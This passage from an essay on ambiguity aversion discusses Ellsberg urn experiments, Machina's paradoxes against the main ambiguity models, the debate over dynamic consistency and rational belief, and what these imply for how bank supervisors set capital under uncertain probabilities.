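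The unknown urn had either two colours or ten. For someone who treats the colours alike, a bet on one of ten colours has a 10% chance of winning, and a bet on nine of them has a 90% chance.

| Probability if all colours are equally likely | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the known urn at first | 33.5% | 68.3% | 53.2% |
| Chose the unknown urn at first | 49.4% | 22.1% | 35.3% |
| Mean matching probability | 22% | 40% | 69% |
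| Median matching probability | 10% | 39% | 89% |

When the chance of winning was low, more people chose the unknown urn than avoided it. This pattern is called insensitivity. People move all unknown likelihoods towards 50%, which makes long shots attractive and near-certainties unattractive. The means overstate the effect, since the medians at 10% and 90% are almost neutral. Careless answers could also produce part of it, because an error at 10% can raise the matching probability by up to 89 points but lower it by only 9. Between a fifth and a third of the subjects contradicted themselves on later questions that checked their earlier answers. Still, the measure predicted behaviour outside the survey, as more insensitive people were less likely to own shares, even after allowing for education, wealth and financial literacy.

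Capital rules are about losses, for which there is much less evidence of general ambiguity aversion. L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018), in *Off the Charts*, measured the attitudes of almost 3,000 students in 30 countries and found ambiguity aversion for gains in every country, but much weaker aversion for losses. In both cases attitudes changed systematically with the probability. Some other experiments have found that most people prefer ambiguity when they face losses.

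Positions A and B lose money only rarely, and insensitivity makes people treat B's rare loss as more likely than it is. Someone with the mean values in the table treats a loss with a likelihood of 10% like one with a known chance of 22% if she thinks of it as an unlikely event. If she thinks of it as a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, she treats that as 69%, which leaves 31% for the loss. This assumes that she applies the same weights to losses as to gains. She should then dislike B more than A. But she should prefer B′, which loses 100 unless B's event happens, to A′, because she treats likely losses as less likely than they are.

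A person who believes that B's event has a probability above 2% would have both preferences, so they are not Ellsberg's pattern. They conflict with probabilities only when all the unlikely events are considered together. Almost no one in the Dutch survey asked to switch to a different colour, so the subjects seem to have considered the colours interchangeable. If each of ten colours has a matching probability of 22%, the total is 220%, which no probability measure allows.

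#### How common is ambiguity aversion?

Studies disagree about how common ambiguity aversion is. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Ambiguity Aversion Affects Investment Choices* describes a survey of about 300 investors and 230 non-investors in the Netherlands, who chose among bets on a familiar share, a local and a foreign stock index, and Bitcoin. About 58% were ambiguity-averse and 30% ambiguity-seeking. By contrast, *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions* reports that a large majority of subjects were ambiguity-neutral when they could choose which events to bet on.

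*What I Disbelieve* (2026) cites a review of 40 Ellsberg experiments in which slightly more than half of the subjects were ambiguity-averse. In its own study, only 6.4% were. Those subjects rated how firmly they disbelieved statements about the urn instead of placing bets, and the authors concede that the simplified task may have influenced the result. The low figure suggests that people can hold coherent beliefs about an unknown urn, but it is weak evidence of what they would pay for a bet on it.

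The evidence therefore supports the claim that many people, though far from all, treat equal probabilities differently. The evidence that people generally dislike unclear probabilities is weaker, and it is weakest for losses, the case that matters for risk measures.

### Choices that contradict all the main models

Even where people do avoid ambiguity, the standard models may describe them badly. In 2009 Machina published two examples that challenge Choquet expected utility. One of them, the reflection example, uses an urn with 100 balls. Fifty are marked 1 or 2, and the other fifty are marked 3 or 4, both in unknown proportions. The prizes are in thousands of dollars:

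| Ball | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| G | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| F reversed | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| G reversed | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The information about balls 1 and 2 mirrors the information about balls 4 and 3, so a person should be indifferent between F and its reversal, and likewise for G. But she may prefer G to F because the unknown proportions matter for both sets of fifty balls under F. Under G they matter only for the second fifty, since the first fifty all pay $4,000. L'Haridon and Placido confirmed in a 2010 experiment that people make such choices.

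Choquet expected utility does not allow this preference. F and G pay at least $4,000 on the same balls, but F pays $8,000 on ball 2 and G pays it on ball 3. The comparison therefore depends only on the weights of these two balls, which are equal by symmetry, so the person must be indifferent.

The other models fail for a different reason. Let x and y be the probabilities of balls 2 and 3 under some model of the urn. With linear utility, the expected prizes are

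F: 2 + 4x + 4y

G: 2 + 8y

G reversed: 2 + 8x

Under every model, F is therefore worth the average of G and its reversal. A person who satisfies the uncertainty aversion axiom likes this average at least as much as G, so she cannot prefer G to F. The same argument works for a curved utility function, with unequal weights in the average. Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido (2011) show in *Ambiguity Models and the Machina Paradoxes* that Machina's examples contradict maxmin, variational preferences, alpha-maxmin and the smooth model as well as Choquet expected utility.

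Siniscalchi (2008), in *Machina's Reflection Example and VEU Preferences*, compares these models with his vector expected utility, which starts from one baseline model and adds an adjustment for exposure to ambiguity. Suppose the adjustment subtracts the square root of the spread between the two prizes in each half of the urn. The spreads are 4 and 4 for F, and 0 and 8 for G, so the adjustment subtracts 4 from F and 2.83 from G. If the baseline values are equal, G is better. *Ambiguity Aversion With Three Outcomes Comment* reports the first test of a later example by Machina, which needs only one source of uncertainty. It also concludes that Machina's paradoxes count against many theories of ambiguity.

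These results matter more to psychologists than to supervisors, for whom the rejected prediction seems the better advice. F has the same expected value under every model as a portfolio of half of G and half of its reversal, and it is hard to see why a bank should have to hold extra capital for diversifying between two unknown proportions.

### Plans, news and free information

Evidence that people make Ellsberg choices does not settle whether those choices are rational. In 2009, *Economics and Philosophy* published an exchange on this question that began with Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique, *The ambiguity aversion literature*. They argue that anyone who accepts these choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would find absurd, such as aversion to information and sensitivity to sunk costs.

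Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, shows how this happens. A maxmin decision maker who considers every split between black and yellow possible values a $100 bet on "black or yellow" at $66.7 and one on "red or yellow" at $33.3. Suppose that yellow always wins, and that she can choose between red and black after learning whether the ball is yellow.

1. Before the announcement, she plans to choose black, since this gives her the bet on "black or yellow".
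2. She learns that the ball is not yellow. Updating each model by Bayes' rule, she now finds that the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1, and that of black between 0 and 2/3.
3. The bet on red is now worth $33.3 and the bet on black nothing, so she chooses red.

If she foresees this switch, she knows that she will end up with the bet on "red or yellow" after the announcement. She would pay up to $33.3 to avoid hearing the announcement, although it is free and true.

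She could instead stick to her plan and choose black. But if yellow had paid nothing, she would have planned to choose red. Her choice after the announcement would then depend on what yellow would have paid, even though yellow has been ruled out. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to letting a sunk cost influence a decision. An expected utility maximiser never has this problem, because the sure-thing principle makes the payoff on yellow irrelevant both before and after the announcement. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prefer to explain Ellsberg choices as habits that people apply in the wrong setting, much as in the two-ball example.

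Siniscalchi replied in the same exchange that information keeps its value under ambiguity. The person in the example dislikes losing her commitment to the plan. If she could bind herself to choose black, the announcement would not harm her, and she would welcome information that improved her options. Anyone who expects her preferences to change faces a similar trade-off between flexibility and commitment. This answers the charge of absurdity, but she still needs some way to bind herself.

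In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider had already given a condition under which a maxmin decision maker never reverses her plans. Her set of priors must contain every combination of the models' probabilities for the news with the models' probabilities after the news. In the example, the probability that the ball is not yellow ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability of red given that it is not yellow. Combining these freely makes the overall probability of red range from 1/9 to 1, although she knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red.

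With this larger set, "black or yellow" is worth nothing in the worst case, while "red or yellow" is still worth $33.3. She now chooses red both before and after the announcement. Her plans are consistent, but she no longer makes Ellsberg's second choice, and she must act as if she did not know the one probability she was sure of. The condition works best when the order of the news is fixed in advance and the models disagree mostly about each step separately.

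### Beliefs without grounds

The critique compares Ellsberg's subjects with people who have a single probability for every event. Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler objected in the exchange that such a probability also needs justification. Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent, but they do not help her choose between 1% and 5% for B's event. If her evidence favours neither figure, picking one at random makes her consistent without making her belief reasonable. They think it may be more rational to admit that she has no such belief.

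Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concede in *Rejoinder* that Bayesian theory does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. This matters for risk management, where the source of the probabilities is usually the main difficulty. However, a lack of grounds for choosing one probability measure does not by itself justify any particular rule for making decisions with several, such as maxmin.

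Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics that the standard models fail to justify Ellsberg choices. Dropping an axiom permits these choices but gives no reason for them, and the same behaviour could come from a mere taste for some sources of uncertainty over others. He also points out that if ambiguity aversion is rational, the difficulties it raises in dynamic choice, with plans and news, may be real ones that people have to live with rather than evidence against it.

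His own proposal is that a person with several reasonable models should look for robust choices, meaning choices she can justify without an arbitrary pick among the models. He illustrates it with a version of Pascal's wager, in which a man chooses between a secular life and one of many rival faiths:

| | His god exists | Another god exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows one faith | +9 | −11 | −1 |
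| Lives a secular life | −10 | −10 | 0 |

A faith is the better choice only if the probability of its god exceeds 5%. Considered alone, any faith might meet this threshold, since the man has no evidence against a probability of 5%. But if there are more than 20 faiths and the evidence for all of them is the same, he cannot give each god more than 5%. Whichever faith he picked, he would be acting on a hope that he could not consistently extend to the others, so Nehring concludes he should live a secular life.

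On this view, robustness is a property of choosing an option from a particular set, and adding or removing other options can change which choice is reasonable. This violates a standard condition of consistent choice. Nehring shows that keeping that condition and giving up independence instead leads to a version of maxmin, which he calls semi-rational.

If a supervisor charges each loan to the two kinds of borrower in the earlier example for its own worst case, she uses 3% for both kinds, although no single model gives both kinds 3%. She makes the same mistake as the man with the many faiths. Applying the worst case to the bank's total position avoids the contradiction.

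### The question for a supervisor

Most of this debate is about people deciding for themselves. A person's dislike of unknown urns may be a matter of taste, and if it persists after she has heard the arguments explained, there is little more to say. The 20% to 30% of Halevy's trained subjects who still treated the unknown urn differently may have had such a taste.

A supervisor sets capital to protect depositors and taxpayers, and must be able to justify it to banks. The length of the records is a valid reason, because the short record for B's event gives her less evidence about its probability than the long record for A's, whatever she feels about ambiguity. Her own taste and the average attitude in a survey are not valid reasons. If she copied the Dutch subjects, she would favour investments with unknown chances of a large gain.

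The supervisor also faces many draws from the same urn, so the habit that Halevy describes as misplaced in a one-ball experiment is sound for her. Suppose that one bank sells 100 contracts that each lose 1 independently with probability 2%. Another bank sells the 100 contracts into which an earlier example split B. Their probabilities are all 1% with weight 3/4, or all 5% with weight 1/4.

| | Known probability | Doubtful probability |
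|---|---|---|
| Probability that one contract loses | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of more than 5 losses | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| ES at 97.5% of all 100 contracts | 5.8 | 9.1 |

The supervisor can require more capital from the second bank without violating law invariance, because the two portfolios have different laws under the averaged model. Considering portfolios instead of single contracts therefore removes part of the case for unequal treatment. The case still holds for a single large position such as B, and whenever she does not trust the weights 3/4 and 1/4.

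Commitment is easier for a supervisor than for a private person, since she can publish a rule and follow it. But the rule must also determine how capital responds to news, and a worst-case rule can respond badly. Suppose an informant says whether A's event will happen, and the chance that he is right is somewhere between 40% and 60%. Whether he says that it will or that it won't, the event's probability then ranges from 1.3% to 3.0% across the models, so the worst-case ES of A rises from 80 to 100.

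Epstein and Schneider's condition would remove this inconsistency by requiring capital of 100 from the start, so the long record of A's event would no longer lower the bank's charge. Averaging over the informant's possible reliability, with equal weights on 40% and 60%, would leave the probability at 2% and the capital at 80. The supervisor could also decide in advance to count only audited records and ignore informants. She would then keep the distinction between A and B, but she would sometimes ignore a warning that turns out to be right.
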